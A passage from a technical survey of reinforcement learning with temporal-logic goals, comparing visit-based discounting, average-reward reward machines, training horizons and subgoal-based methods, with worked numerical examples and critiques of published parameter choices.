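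Temporary visits can mislead the agent much more seriously. At γ = 0.99, a plan with 230 visits followed by certain failure ranks above a plan that succeeds with probability 0.9. The failing plan needs 2,302 visits to rank higher at γ = 0.999, and 23,025 at γ = 0.9999. Raising γ therefore reduces this error and, unlike under ordinary discounting, does not increase the error caused by visit frequency.

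The scheme also handles the risky crossing from the third section, where no penalty worked for a crash probability of 0.0001. At γ = 0.99, the scaled value is 0.99 for crossing and taking the slow loop, 0.98 for crossing and taking the fast loop, and 0 for staying put, so the robot crosses and takes the slow loop. It does so at every γ, because the crossing lowers both loops' values by the same factor.

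Still, no fixed γ is high enough for every environment. In the previous section's leaky room, each step of waiting fails with probability δ, which is also the probability that a jump succeeds. Every safe step is an accepting visit, so an agent that waits makes about 1/δ visits before it fails. Jumping raises its chance of meeting the goal by only δ. For that gain to outweigh the reward from the temporary visits, 1 − γ has to be below about δ². For δ = 0.001, γ must be above 0.999999.

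### Smaller rewards for the first visits

Under eventual discounting, the first visits earn the most, although they are the weakest evidence of whether visits will continue. In *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023) generalise the scheme so that the designer can make later visits earn more. They add a counter to the product MDP to record the number of accepting visits so far, up to a maximum K. When the counter is at n, an accepting visit earns Rₙ and multiplies all later rewards by 1 − Rₙ. The designer can set each Rₙ to any value above 0 and up to a limit U. Other steps earn nothing and have a discount factor γ.

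The link between reward and discount keeps the total fixed. If the rest of a successful run is worth 1, then the run is worth Rₙ + (1 − Rₙ) · 1 = 1 from the current visit on, whatever Rₙ is. Apart from the cost of time, a failing run with N visits is worth

1 − (1 − R₀) · (1 − R₁) · … · (1 − Rₙ₋₁), with n = N

which is at most 1 − (1 − U)ᴺ. With a maximum count of K = 0, the reward is the same at every visit, and this is the scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues with γ_B = 1 − U.

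In their experiments, Shao and Kwiatkowska let the reward grow in proportion to the count. With U = 0.1 and K = 10, the first visit earns nothing, the second earns 0.01, and every visit from the eleventh on earns 0.1. If time is not discounted, ten visits followed by failure are worth 0.37, compared with 0.65 if every visit earns 0.1.

Shao and Kwiatkowska prove that for every finite environment there are values of U and γ for which all such rewards lead to an optimal policy. They also suggest how to choose these values:

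U = 1 / C and γ = 1 − 1 / (C · L + D)

C is the expected number of accepting visits on failing runs. D is the expected number of steps without a visit before a successful run settles, and L is the expected number of steps from one visit to the next after it settles. For C = D = 10 and L = 1, the formulas give U = 0.1 and γ = 0.95.

This choice isn't always sufficient, although Shao and Kwiatkowska say it is. Suppose one plan makes ten visits and then fails for certain, while another takes ten steps without a visit and then visits at every step forever. If every visit earns 0.1 and γ = 0.95, the failing plan is worth 0.65, more than the successful plan's 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60. The growing rewards avoid this particular mistake, and so does γ = 0.99, the value Shao and Kwiatkowska used.

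The paper's advice for environments where C and D are unknown is also too optimistic. It states that both are at most the number of states divided by the smallest positive transition probability. A counterexample is a game in which the agent tosses a fair coin until it gets ten heads in a row and then fails, and every toss is an accepting visit. The game needs 11 states and its smallest probability is 1/2, so the bound would be 22, but the average number of tosses is 2,046. With U = 1/22 at every visit, the game is worth 0.99 even though it always ends in failure.

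The experiments fit the theory better than these formulas do. One environment has a row of accepting cells that is easy to find but leads to a dead end. The best plan goes through a gate that lets the agent pass only some of the time. The agent must therefore choose between temporary visits and a plan that can fail, which is where visit-based discounting is weakest. Shao and Kwiatkowska trained each method 100 times and used a model checker to calculate the exact probability that the learned policies satisfy the goal.

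The agent with the counter learned faster and more steadily than agents using the schemes of Bozkurt and colleagues and of Hahn and colleagues. A method by Hasanbeig and colleagues, which has no guarantee of optimality, failed to converge. When Shao and Kwiatkowska raised U to 0.5 or lowered γ to 0.9, their agent no longer found the best policy. Stricter values than necessary, such as U = 0.01 or γ = 0.995, did no harm. Stricter values are therefore the safer choice for a designer who is unsure, at least in an environment of this size.

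In the two larger environments, much of the gain came from counterfactual replay. On a slippery 8 × 8 grid, the agents with replay found the best policy after about 150,000 steps, while the three earlier methods had barely begun to improve after 1.2 million. In an office patrol task, replay alone worked better than the counter alone, and using both worked best.

Shao's doctoral thesis, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, restates the reward scheme and its theorem and explicitly states the assumption that the environment has finitely many states and actions. In a continuous environment, a run may never settle into a set of states that it keeps revisiting. In that case, the finite runs seen in training guarantee nothing about the agent's long-run behaviour. The thesis leaves guarantees for continuous environments as an open problem.

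## Does maximising average reward work instead?

An agent that maximises limit-average reward gains nothing by starting sooner, and visits to a goal state don't raise its average if they eventually stop. For goals of reaching a state or staying safe, a very simple reward makes the highest-scoring plan the one most likely to succeed, whatever the transition probabilities. Goals that require visiting a state again and again forever need a more complex reward, because the average still rises with the frequency of the visits.

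### Reaching a target and staying safe

Alur and colleagues handle both simple goals with a reward machine that has only two memory states. For F goal, the agent receives 0 at every step until it reaches the target and 1 at every step afterwards, wherever it goes. A run that reaches the target has an average reward of 1, however long it takes, and any other run has an average of 0. A policy's expected average reward therefore equals its satisfaction probability. For a safety goal such as G ¬b, the agent instead receives 1 at every step until the first violation and 0 from then on.

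Maximising average reward solves the problem in the fourth section, where every discounted reward failed. In that problem, the agent either takes a direct action that succeeds with probability p or waits in a room that it leaves with probability h per step. Waiting has an average reward of 1 for every h above 0, and the direct action has an average reward of p.

It matters that the reward continues after the robot reaches the goal. A planner might instead assign a cost to every step, give a bonus at the goal and send the robot back to the start. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) shows that minimising the average cost may then make the robot loop forever in a low-cost region and never reach the goal. For example, if a trip takes 100 steps at a cost of 1 each and the bonus is 50, the average cost is 0.5 per step. Circling in a place where each step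 costs 0.1 gives a lower average. A bigger bonus can make the robot go to the goal, but it can also change which route is best, because a shorter trip earns the bonus more often.

### Why labels are not enough for a patrol

The goal GF a means visiting region A infinitely often. If each visit earns a reward of 1, maximising average reward repeats the frequency error. In the example from Voloshin and colleagues, the certain plan scores 1/2 and the gamble scores α, so the gamble wins whenever α is greater than 1/2.

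A reward machine can also reward the steps between visits. Suppose it gives 1 for each visit and for each of the 999 steps after it. Every patrol with laps of up to 1,000 steps then has an average reward of 1, so the agent chooses the certain plan. But a patrol with laps of 10,000 steps averages only 0.1, so the agent would prefer a gamble on constant visits that succeeds with probability 0.11. Rewarding more steps after each visit only increases the lap length at which this problem appears.

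Alur and colleagues prove that every finite machine whose only input is the labels has this weakness:

1. A run that is always in A must have a higher average than a run that never is, because the first succeeds and the second fails. A finite machine that reads the same label forever ends up repeating a cycle of memory states, and it has only finitely many such cycles. The difference in averages is therefore at least some fixed ε.
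2. Now let the agent visit A once after every m rounds of a cycle without visits. This run succeeds, but as m grows, its average drops towards that of a run without any visits.
3. Offer the agent a choice between these rare but certain visits and a gamble that leads to constant visits with probability p and otherwise to a dead end. If m is large and p is slightly below 1, the gamble has the higher average.

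The theorem covers machines that a designer derives from the formula alone and uses in every environment. Alur and colleagues left open whether a machine built for a particular set of states and actions could do better.

### Rewarding commitment

It can, as Le, Wagner and colleagues prove in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, but the reward needs memory. They show this using the car that has to visit a petrol station exactly once. If the reward depends only on the current transition, a car that visits once and then stays put forever has the same average reward as a car that never leaves, because a single trip doesn't affect a long-run average. So whenever the successful plan is optimal, the failing one is too. This holds even if the designer knows every transition probability.

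The second counterexample is more surprising, because the agent can meet the goal without any memory. The goal is to keep visiting either of two target states. One action leads with probability p to a target where the agent can stay forever. The other usually leaves the agent where it is, but may have a small chance of producing a visit to the other target. If that chance is zero, the first action is right, so being at the target must give more reward than staying put. If the chance is tiny but positive, repeating the second action is certain to succeed, but almost every step gives the lower reward for staying put. With p close to 1, the first action has the higher average reward, so the agent chooses wrongly. To prevent this, the reward would have to depend on whether the second action ever produces a visit, which is impossible for a reward without memory.

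To see how their reward machine works, first assume the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. Giving a reward of 1 at every step inside an accepting end component would not work, because in the corridor from the first section, an agent could earn the full reward by moving back and forth between red and the middle without ever finishing a lap.

Le and colleagues therefore narrow each accepting component to an accepting simple end component, which permits exactly one action in each state. An agent that follows these actions visits every state in the simple component infinitely often with probability 1, so it keeps visiting an accepting state. Every accepting end component contains a simple one. The procedure for finding it picks a state with several permitted actions, keeps an action that starts a path to an accepting state, drops another, and discards any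 states that are now out of reach. It repeats these steps until each remaining state has one action.

The designer makes a list of simple components that covers every state belonging to one. If a state is in several of them, the first on the list decides which action the agent should take there. The machine then applies three rules:

- It follows the automaton's state, as in the product MDP.
- It gives 1 at every step in a listed state and 0 at every other step.
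- If the agent deviates from the chosen action in a listed state, it gives 0 forever.

Every run now has an average reward of either 1 or 0. If the average is 1, the agent has settled in a simple component, where it succeeds with probability 1, so no policy's expected average exceeds its satisfaction probability. Switching any policy to the chosen actions as soon as it reaches a listed state makes its expected average at least its original satisfaction probability. The policy with the highest expected average is therefore also the most likely to succeed.

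In the corridor, the four product states of a lap form a simple component. The agent receives a reward of 1 at every step, including the steps between the colours, so lap length no longer matters. In the example from Voloshin and colleagues, the certain plan now scores 1 and the gamble scores α.

### When the possible transitions are unknown

The full construction drops the assumption about transitions. The machine also stores every product transition the agent has made so far and computes the list of simple components from these alone, so early lists can be wrong. In the slippery corridor, a lap appears to be a safe component until the agent first slides into blue. The agent receives a reward of 1 per step until then and 0 forever afterwards, so its long-run average is 0, which is correct for a plan that is certain to fail.

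This correction works in general. An agent that stays in a supposed component forever repeats each action infinitely often, so with probability 1 it eventually experiences every outcome those actions can have. If an outcome leads out of the component, the machine removes the component from the list. Because a list can be wrong, an agent that deviates no longer has to lose its reward forever, but only until the next new transition.

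This does not contradict the theorem about label-only machines. Until the next visit, a long wait produces the same labels as an endless one, so a machine that receives only labels has to treat them alike. The machine of Le and colleagues also receives the states and actions. Once the agent has travelled from the waiting place to A and back, the machine has a record of the route and can count the waiting as part of a successful component.

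The extra input also avoids the obstacle to Rabin rewards from the third section. In that example, the agent had to give up one of two rooms, and tossing a coin at every visit to the hub made the plan fail. The new machine selects one room at the hub, so an agent that keeps tossing a coin gets an average reward of 0.

The translation also works for approximate solutions. If a policy's average reward is within ε of the maximum, its probability of satisfying the goal is within ε of the maximum.

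This approach needs a very large memory. The corridor has 16 product states, two actions and four possible next cells, which makes 128 conceivable transitions and about 3 × 10³⁸ possible sets of them. Most of these sets can never occur, but the number still grows exponentially with the size of the environment. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, five memory states are enough, one for each automaton state and one for a deviation.

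### Why "in the limit" gives no stopping time

Even with a good reward, an average-reward algorithm may fail to maximise it, because most such algorithms assume that the agent can undo its mistakes, or at least that every policy ends up in one recurring group of states. Reward machines often break this assumption. After a second visit to the petrol station, for instance, no action can bring the count back to one. The combined system then has several long-run regimes with different average rewards, and the agent can't move freely between them.

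Le and colleagues avoid this by solving a sequence of discounted problems. In round k, the discount factor is 1 − 1/k. A standard algorithm looks for a policy whose return is within 1/k of the best, and fails with probability at most 1/k². These failure probabilities have a finite sum, at most about 1.64, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail.

The remaining rounds eventually find a policy with the best possible average reward. In round k, a policy's return is roughly k times its average reward, plus an amount that stays bounded as k grows. If two policies differ by g in average reward, their returns therefore differ by about g · k, while the permitted error shrinks. Only finitely many deterministic policies depend on the current state alone, so from some round on, every round that doesn't fail finds one with the best average. This is closely related to Blackwell optimality.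 The argument requires deterministic policies because a randomised policy can come arbitrarily close to the best average without reaching it.

The round at which this happens depends on the environment. Suppose one plan earns nothing for the first 100 steps and then always earns 1 per step, while another has a 0.999 chance of earning 1 per step from the start and otherwise earns nothing. Their expected returns in round k are about k − 100 and 0.999k, so the better plan takes the lead only around round 100,000. A learner doesn't know the delay or the difference in success probability in advance, so it can't conclude that a policy is final because it has stayed the same for a thousand rounds.

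No algorithm can remove this uncertainty without prior knowledge of the environment, because neither general LTL goals nor limit-average rewards allow a PAC guarantee. Averaging is part of the problem, since in Alur and colleagues' example with sealed and leaky rooms, a tiny change in the transition probabilities turns the best policy into one that is certain to fail.

Wagner and colleagues found a way to avoid the huge memory if the learner has a simulator that it can query for any state and action. Their algorithm samples every action and works out the maximal end components from the transitions it sees. The reduction from the third section then leaves only a problem of reaching the right final state, which average reward expresses correctly. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of samples needed for each state and action is

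1/p + B/ε²

Here p is the smallest positive probability of a transition inside an end component, B is the longest expected time before a policy settles into its long-run behaviour, and ε is the permitted error. With p = 0.0001, B = 100 and ε = 0.1, both terms are 10,000.

The first term is unavoidable. Suppose one action succeeds half the time, and another leads to a state where each attempt reaches the target with probability β. The first action is best if β is 0, but the second is certain to succeed if β is positive, however small. The learner needs about 1/β samples to tell which is true. It doesn't need them to maximise ordinary average reward, because a reward that comes so rarely hardly affects the average. Wagner and colleagues also can guarantee only that the learner converges in the limit if it has no bounds on p and B.

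### Learning in a single unbroken run

Many learning methods repeatedly reset the agent to its starting state during training, but a robot on a real patrol may have nobody to reset it. In *Translating Omega-Regular Specifications to Average Objectives for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Kazemi, Perez and colleagues introduced a method that learns from one continuous run. They extended it in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2026).

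They use Differential Q-learning, a form of Q-learning without a discount factor. The learner keeps a value Q for each state and action, and a running estimate r̄ of the best average reward. After taking action u in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, it calculates

d = r − r̄ + max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, u)

and adds small multiples of d to both Q(s, u) and r̄. Subtracting r̄ at every step keeps the values finite, so no discount is necessary. The convergence proof assumes a communicating environment, in which the agent can get from any state to any other.

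The product MDP may not be communicating even if the environment is. For the goal "eventually stay in the zone forever, or eventually stay out of it forever", the automaton has a separate accepting state for each option. An agent that has committed to one option can't reach the other, so a bad early choice would keep it from ever trying the better one. Kazemi and colleagues add an action that, for a penalty, returns the automaton to its initial state without moving the robot. Each accepting transition earns a reward of 1.

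Resetting the automaton erases the record of what has happened, so the method applies only to goals that no past event can spoil. For these goals, called absolute liveness goals, adding any finite beginning to a successful run gives another successful run. F goal, FG up and GF y qualify, but G ¬b and the yellow-red-blue patrol do not. The designer could relax the patrol goal to "eventually start satisfying it", which allows any finite number of visits to blue. That may be acceptable if a visit to blue does little harm, but not if a single visit could cause serious damage.

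In a communicating environment, the agent can also always recover, so the best probability of satisfying an absolute liveness goal is either 0 or 1. The agent may still prefer to take accepting transitions frequently, but it doesn't have to risk a permanent dead end to do so. A plain reward for each accepting transition is therefore enough here, although it fails in the example from Voloshin and colleagues.

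The penalty for resetting must exceed a threshold that again depends on unknown probabilities. Suppose a boat must either eventually stay in a dock forever or keep visiting a buoy. Waves push it out of the dock with probability 0.001 per step, so only the buoy plan can succeed. That plan visits the buoy once every ten steps and earns an average reward of 0.1 per step. But the boat could instead sit in the dock, earn 1 per step, and reset the automaton whenever the waves push it out. If the penalty is below about 900, this failing plan has the higher average. A much smaller penalty was enough in most of the experiments by Kazemi and colleagues, who used 1 in eight of their ten environments, 2 in another and 150 in the last.

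The guarantee also covers only policies that depend on the current product state. For FG a, an agent with unlimited memory could stay in the zone for one step before resetting, then two, then three, and so on. The resets become so rare that its average reward is still 1, but it never settles on a successful run of the automaton. Differential Q-learning avoids this by learning policies that don't count steps this way.

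Kazemi and colleagues extend the method to environments with some states that the agent eventually leaves for good under any policy. In these environments, a run that satisfies the goal must also still satisfy it after any finite beginning is removed. GF y meets this condition, but F goal does not.

They also add a second objective, such as saving energy while patrolling. The best policy may then need unlimited memory. For example, if a robot must visit one cell infinitely often but earns 1 per step in another, it can earn the full average by making its visits ever rarer. Their machine comes arbitrarily close to the optimal average with finite memory. The agent collects the ordinary reward most of the time, but at each step the machine has a small chance of switching to a mode that lowers the reward until the next accepting transition. In all seven test environments, the learned policies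 satisfied the goal with probability 1. Their average rewards were within 0.005 of the optimum in six environments and 0.1 below it in the seventh.

In their main experiments, Kazemi and colleagues compared their average-reward method with Hahn and colleagues' final-state scheme and Bozkurt and colleagues' method with two discount factors. They used ten environments with 4 to 2,592 states. In each environment, they trained each method with 200 random combinations of settings, for 10 million steps each, and never reset the environment. In many environments, the two older methods failed with every combination. The average-reward method reached a satisfaction probability of 1 with at least some combinations in every environment, though its results also depended on the settings.

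In a second test, the older methods could reset the environment, and Kazemi and colleagues tuned all the settings by hand. All three methods then found optimal policies. The average-reward method, still without resets, was the fastest in three environments and the slowest in three others. The table gives training times in seconds for four of the ten environments.

| Environment | Product states | Average reward, no resets | Hahn and colleagues, with resets | Bozkurt and colleagues, with resets |
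|---|---|---|---|---|
| frozenSmall | 64 | 0.99 | 20.23 | 9.88 |
| windy | 366 | 1.40 | 1.81 | 2.61 |
| doublegrid | 5,183 | 16.43 | 3.45 | 3.09 |
| busyRingMC4 | 15,426 | 6.08 | 3.94 | 2.33 |

In the two largest environments, the average-reward method took about 2.6 and 5.3 times as long as the fastest alternative. The extra time is reasonable where resets are impossible, but these results give little reason to switch where resets are available. Kazemi and colleagues also stored a separate value for every product state and action, and left function approximation, which larger environments would require, to future work.

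## Can an agent with the right objective still look too short a way ahead?

Most of the failures so far came from objectives that ranked plans wrongly. But a real learner has only estimates of how good each action is, and those estimates can leave out most of the future even if the objective counts all of it.

Researchers call both problems myopia, but the remedies differ. If an agent with exact values would still choose the wrong plan, the designer has to change the objective. If it would choose the right plan, the designer can keep the objective but has to change how the agent estimates values or uses them to choose actions.

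### Training runs that end too soon

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is only a rough time scale, and rewards beyond it still count. Rewards from step k onwards make up a share γᵏ of the total weight. At γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps, but 37% of the weight lies beyond step 100 and 45% beyond step 80. The share falls below 1% only after about 460 steps.

Trainers often divide training into episodes of fixed length. A learner that estimates a plan's value by adding up the rewards of an 80-step episode ignores 45% of what the objective counts. Under ordinary discounting, longer episodes solve this problem. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) cites a result that, for any chosen margin, planning some finite number of steps ahead is enough to come within that margin of the best policy.

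Visit-based discounting offers no such number, because the weight of a visit depends on how many visits came before it, however long they took. Take the second section's choice between the long corridor, with laps of 40 steps, and the short one, with laps of 4 steps and a door that jams with probability 0.85. Eventual discounting correctly ranks the long corridor first. But an 80-step episode that starts at the first visit contains only 2 visits in the long corridor and 20 in the short one. At γ = 0.99, the estimated scaled values are then

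long corridor: 1 − 0.99² = 0.020

short corridor: 0.15 × (1 − 0.99²⁰) = 0.027

The estimate misses 98% of the long corridor's value, so the agent chooses the door that jams. Cutting the episodes short makes the agent prefer frequent visits again. The estimates reliably favour the long corridor only if episodes last more than 360 steps. Raising γ protects the agent from being misled by temporary visits, but it also requires longer episodes, nearly 4,000 steps at γ = 0.999.

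Voloshin and colleagues train on runs of T steps, and the version of their method that adjusts the policy directly sums rewards only up to step T. They note that T must be long enough for the automaton to reach an accepting state, and they consider T long enough if it is at least the number of automaton states with jump transitions. This condition doesn't account for travel time, so for FG y it allows runs of a single step even if the yellow zone is fifty steps away.

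Q-learning is less prone to the problem because its updates can pass information about later visits from one episode to another. This works only if the trainer doesn't treat the last step of an episode as the end of the task and some episodes reach the later states.

A designer can't raise γ and lengthen the episodes without limit. *Reward Tweaking* (2020) reports that a standard deep learning algorithm, TD3, failed on a task once γ exceeded 0.99, and suggests that practical algorithms work only up to some maximum γ. But too low a γ is also a problem when the agent must gather information before it acts. In two environments of this kind, *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compared an agent designed to value information with one that planned for reward alone. At γ = 0.9, the two behaved identically because the horizon was shorter than the number of observations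 they needed. At γ = 0.99, the agent that valued information had a success rate 7 percentage points higher in one environment and 22 points higher in the other.

### When a shorter horizon helps

Planning less far ahead can also improve a policy. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) study an agent that estimates the transition probabilities from data and then plans as if the estimates were exact. They distinguish the objective's discount factor, γₑ, which is used to evaluate the finished policy, from the discount factor the agent plans with, γ, which can be smaller.

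If γ is 0, the agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and errors in the estimated transitions can't mislead it. As γ grows, the plan depends more on those estimates. Jiang and colleagues prove that the number of policies that are optimal for at least one set of transition probabilities never falls as γ rises. It can grow from one policy to almost all of them. With little data, a planner with so many candidates is likely to overfit, choosing a policy that suits the errors in its model.

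For rewards between 0 and 1, Jiang and colleagues bound how much return the agent can lose compared with the best policy:

(γₑ − γ) / ((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) + 2/(1 − γ)² · √( log(2·S·A·Π/δ) / 2n )

Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, Π is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ, and n is the number of samples for each state-action pair. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The first term is the loss from looking less far ahead, and it vanishes when γ equals γₑ. The second is the loss from the inaccurate model, and it rises with γ and falls with more data. The best γ is therefore an intermediate value that increases as data accumulate.

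The formula explains the direction of the effect better than its size. In an environment with ten states and two actions, no policy can lose more than 100 at γₑ = 0.99. If the agent also plans with γ = 0.99, the formula's bound drops below 100 only after about 270,000 samples for each state and action (with δ = 0.05).

The experiments are more convincing. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments of this size and gave the agent between 5 and 50 short runs of data. Although γₑ was 0.99, the best planning γ averaged below 0.65, and it rose with the amount of data. They found the same pattern in a large problem where the agent had an accurate simulator but could run only a limited number of simulations before each move. An intermediate planning depth always worked best, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations. A designer can choose γ by cross-validation, planning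 on one part of the data and testing the plan on the rest. In the random environments, this did nearly as well as the best fixed γ for every amount of data.

Later work supports the finding. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) repeated the random-environment experiment and also found that intermediate values of γ did best. *POMRL* (2022) showed that the best horizon is longer when the agent has good prior knowledge of the transitions, for example from related tasks.

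However, all these studies evaluate policies by their discounted return. For a goal that must hold forever, planning with a small γ can cause a loss that no amount of data removes. For example, the slow lift in the fourth section comes with probability 0.001 at each step. An agent that plans with γ = 0.9 would take an immediate gamble with a 1% chance of success instead of waiting for the lift, even if it knows the lift's probability exactly. A short horizon makes sense while data are scarce, but the designer has to lengthen it as the model improves.

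### A dead end with any value at all

Visit-based discounting creates a different problem, unrelated to the length of the runs. A step without an accepting visit earns nothing and is not discounted, so the Bellman equation only requires the state's value to equal the average value of the states that follow. In a dead end, any value meets that requirement as long as all the states share it.

Xuan and colleagues demonstrate this with three states. From the initial state s₁, action α leads to s₂, an accepting state where the agent stays forever. Action β leads to s₃, a dead end where it also stays forever. If γ_B is the discount factor for accepting visits, the equations are

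V(s₂) = (1 − γ_B) + γ_B · V(s₂)

V(s₃) = V(s₃)

The only solution of the first equation is V(s₂) = 1, but every number solves the second. The true value of s₃ is 0, since the agent receives no reward there. If the learner's estimate is 2, though, no update will correct it, and the agent will choose the dead end.

An estimate of 2 can easily arise because trainers often start with high estimates so that the agent tries every action. Some experiments in *Reward Machines* (2020) started all estimates at 2 and used γ = 0.9 at every step. With that discount, each full update in a dead end like s₃ lowers the estimate by a tenth, so it falls below 1 after seven updates. With the γ of 0.99999 that Bozkurt and colleagues chose for steps without a visit, the equation still has only one solution, but the estimate takes about 69,000 full updates to fall below 1, and with γ = 1 it never falls.

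Xuan and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, the true values are the only solution if γ is below 1. If γ is 1, this also holds provided that the estimates are 0 in every rejecting component. A rejecting component is a set of non-accepting states that the agent keeps moving among and can never leave under its policy. These states aren't known in advance, but a learner can start with an estimate of 0 everywhere. Each update inside a rejecting component then replaces a 0 with an average of 0s, so the estimates there stay at 0.

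*Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward* proves that repeated updates from 0 do reach the true values when γ is 1. A single update may not reduce the largest error. But from every state outside the rejecting components, the agent has some chance of reaching either an accepting state, where γ_B shrinks the error, or a rejecting component, where the error is already 0. Let n be the number of non-accepting states outside the rejecting components, and let ε be the smallest positive transition probability. Every n + 1 updates then multiply the largest error by at most

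1 − (1 − γ_B) · εⁿ

For n = 10 and γ_B = 0.99, this bound guarantees a hundredfold reduction in error after about 5,000 updates if transitions are deterministic, and after about 5.2 million if ε is 0.5. Ordinary discounting at 0.99 takes 460 updates. The bound describes the worst case, and convergence is usually much faster.

The proof assumes a fixed policy, but a learner keeps changing its policy, which can make a correct value wrong. In the fifth section's tie example, the state's value is 1 while the agent takes the accepting action. If the agent then switches to the other action, the equation becomes V = V, so the estimate stays at 1 even though the agent will never make another visit.

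### Putting the task off forever

A tie can also make an agent wait forever, even when all its values are correct. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (Sharpless et al., 2026) gives an example with two states, 0 and 1. At each step the agent chooses which state to be in next, and its goal is to reach state 1 eventually.

Without discounting, both actions always have value 1, because an agent that chooses 0 now can still choose 1 at the next step. If it breaks the tie in favour of 0 every time, it never succeeds.

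Ordinary discounting would break this tie. At γ = 0.99, going to state 1 at once is worth 0.99, and waiting one step first is worth 0.9801. As So and colleagues point out, always taking the action with the highest value is optimal in a discounted MDP. But moving γ closer to 1 to limit the preference for early success also narrows the gap between the two values. At γ = 0.99999 the gap is about 0.00001, which errors in the value estimates can easily hide.

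The method of So and colleagues keeps the undiscounted objective and adds a timer. It finds the smallest number of steps, t, within which the agent can do as well as it could with unlimited time. The agent then acts to meet that deadline, and the timer drops by one at every step. In the example, the smallest deadline is one step. Choosing 0 would use up the time without reaching state 1, so only choosing 1 has the highest value. In a variant of the method, the agent doesn't store the timer but recomputes the shortest deadline from its current state at every step, which So and colleagues prove is also optimal.

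Recurring goals have the same problem in every cycle. "Always eventually A and always eventually B" means reaching A, then B, then starting over, so the agent can put off any of these visits forever. The fix is to put the visits in a fixed order, give each its own deadline, and repeat the sequence.

This solution relies on So and colleagues' assumption that each action has exactly one outcome. In the slow lift example, the agent succeeds with probability 1 given unlimited time but with a lower probability under any deadline, so there is no smallest sufficient deadline. Hahn and colleagues' random tie-breaking still works with the slow lift.

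Delay is also a problem for safety filters, which check each action that another controller proposes and replace it if it would make the goal unreachable. Such a filter can approve every action of a controller that never does the task, because the goal stays reachable. For this reason, So and colleagues can guarantee success only if every "eventually" and "until" in the formula has a deadline. They tested their filter on a small drone whose controller was trying only to reach a worksite. Without a filter, or with one that enforced only the safety rules, the drone crashed or got stuck. With a filter for the whole formula, it fulfilled the task. This is encouraging, although the formula included recurring visits without a deadline, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

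### Taking the nearest subgoal

Many systems split a formula into subgoals and learn to reach them one at a time. This makes learning easier, but a good way to reach one subgoal may rule out the next.

An agent that considers only its current subgoal can fail at the whole task, as *LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021) shows with a map of two rooms. One room contains a blue and a red square, the other a blue and a green square. The door locks behind the agent, so it can visit only one room. The task is either "blue, then red" or "blue, then green", with equal probability. Because both tasks begin with blue, an agent that knows only its current subgoal has no reason to prefer either room, and it succeeds half the time. An agent that knows the whole task can always succeed.

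A single choice like this can make a patrol fail. If the nearest yellow zone is in a room whose door locks behind the agent, and the only red zone is outside, an agent that heads for the nearest yellow zone will never complete a lap. Its probability of satisfying the patrol task is then 0, even if a second yellow zone a little further away would have let it continue forever.

*Reward Machines* describes the same weakness in its own hierarchical method. The method learns a separate small policy for each transition between the machine's memory states, and a higher-level policy chooses among them. Each small policy earns a bonus for completing its transition, so it learns to complete it as fast as possible. If the task is to bring coffee to an office, the agent goes to the nearest coffee station, even if a more distant one would make the whole trip shorter. Raising γ doesn't help, because the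 small policy's rewards end as soon as the agent has the coffee. *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also states that the best combination of such small policies is in general not the best policy for the whole task.

In one experiment, a simulated robot had to run back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps. The hierarchical method completed about six laps. A method that learned values for the whole task completed nine, because it had learned to brake before each turning point, while the hierarchical agent ran past at full speed. But when the robot had to run in one direction through a series of points, the hierarchical method did best of all, because the fastest way to each point was also a good start on the next stretch.

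### Does it help to show the agent the whole task?

Vaezipoor and colleagues give the policy the whole remaining formula. After each step, a rewriting rule removes what the agent has done, so "blue, then green" becomes "green" once the agent has reached blue. They prove that a policy based on the current state and the remaining formula can do as well as one that remembers the full history.

Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate (*Jaxolotl*, 2026) compared six methods that train a single agent to follow many different formulas. Two of them, GCRL-LTL and GenZ-LTL (*One Subgoal at a Time*, 2025), give the policy only the current subgoal. The other four also give it information about the rest of the task. They are LTL2Action, DeepLTL (Jackermeier and Abate), SemLTL (*Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*, 2026) and StructLTL (Jackermeier, Giuri and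 colleagues, *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, 2026).

In a test that resembles the two locked rooms, the agent first enters one of two conveyor belts, which it can't leave. Both belts pass the same early subgoals, but only one leads to the last subgoal. GenZ-LTL and GCRL-LTL succeeded 50% of the time whenever the task had more than one subgoal. GCRL-LTL plans the complete sequence of subgoals in advance, but this didn't help because the policy that chose the belt received only the current subgoal. The other methods generally kept high success rates even with 32 subgoals.

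In a harder test, a robot moves among coloured zones. If it enters a purple zone, all the green zones disappear for the rest of the episode, so it has to avoid purple whenever it will need green later.

| Method | What the policy receives | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| StructLTL | current and later subgoals | 92.7% |
| DeepLTL | current and later subgoals | 83.6% |
| GenZ-LTL | current subgoal | 70.0% |
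| SemLTL | whole remaining task | 67.5% |
| GCRL-LTL | current subgoal | 66.9% |
| LTL2Action | whole remaining task | 44.2% |

SemLTL did no better than the methods that see one subgoal at a time. Information about later subgoals can help an agent plan ahead only if the agent learns to use it.

Working on one subgoal at a time also has advantages. *One Subgoal at a Time* argues that a policy given whole sequences of subgoals may face longer ones than it saw in training, and that it is hard to decide how many subgoals to show it. On the general tasks in the comparison by Jackermeier and colleagues, GenZ-LTL succeeded almost every time in the three environments where it could use a hand-designed filter to remove everything irrelevant to the current subgoal from the agent's observations.

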